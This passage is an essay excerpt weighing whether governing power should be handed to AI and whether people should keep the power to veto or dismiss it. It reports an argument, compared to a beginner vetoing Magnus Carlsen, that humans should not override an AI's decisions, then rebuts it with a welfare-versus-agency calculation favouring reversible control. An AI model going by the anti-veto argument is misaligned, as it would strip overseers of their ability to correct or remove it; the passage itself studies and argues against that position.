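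Bentham's Bulldog asks why giving power to AI should be considered riskier than leaving it with people, who might later give it to AI. Giving it to AI is harder to reverse, although both arrangements can last too long and people have kept harmful institutions for centuries. People who keep power this year can hand it over next year, when they know more about AI, but if they hand it over this year to an AI far more capable than they are, they may never get it back unless the AI chooses to return it.

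Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handover be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But the same article argues against letting people veto an AI's decisions, because that would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If that argument is good, it also counts against letting people dismiss the AI, since they could dismiss it for making a correct but unpopular decision. In its summary of a podcast with Adelstein, Forethought compares the alternative to tying ourselves to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

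The chess comparison works only if the quality of the moves is all that matters. Suppose the power to dismiss the AI leads to mistakes that lower welfare from 100 to 80, but keeps agency at 0.75 instead of 0.50. Anyone whose λ is above 20 / 0.25 = 80 then ranks reversible AI government above the irreversible kind. So someone with a λ of 100 should want to keep the power to take back control, even though they rank the AI-managed world above the human-run one.
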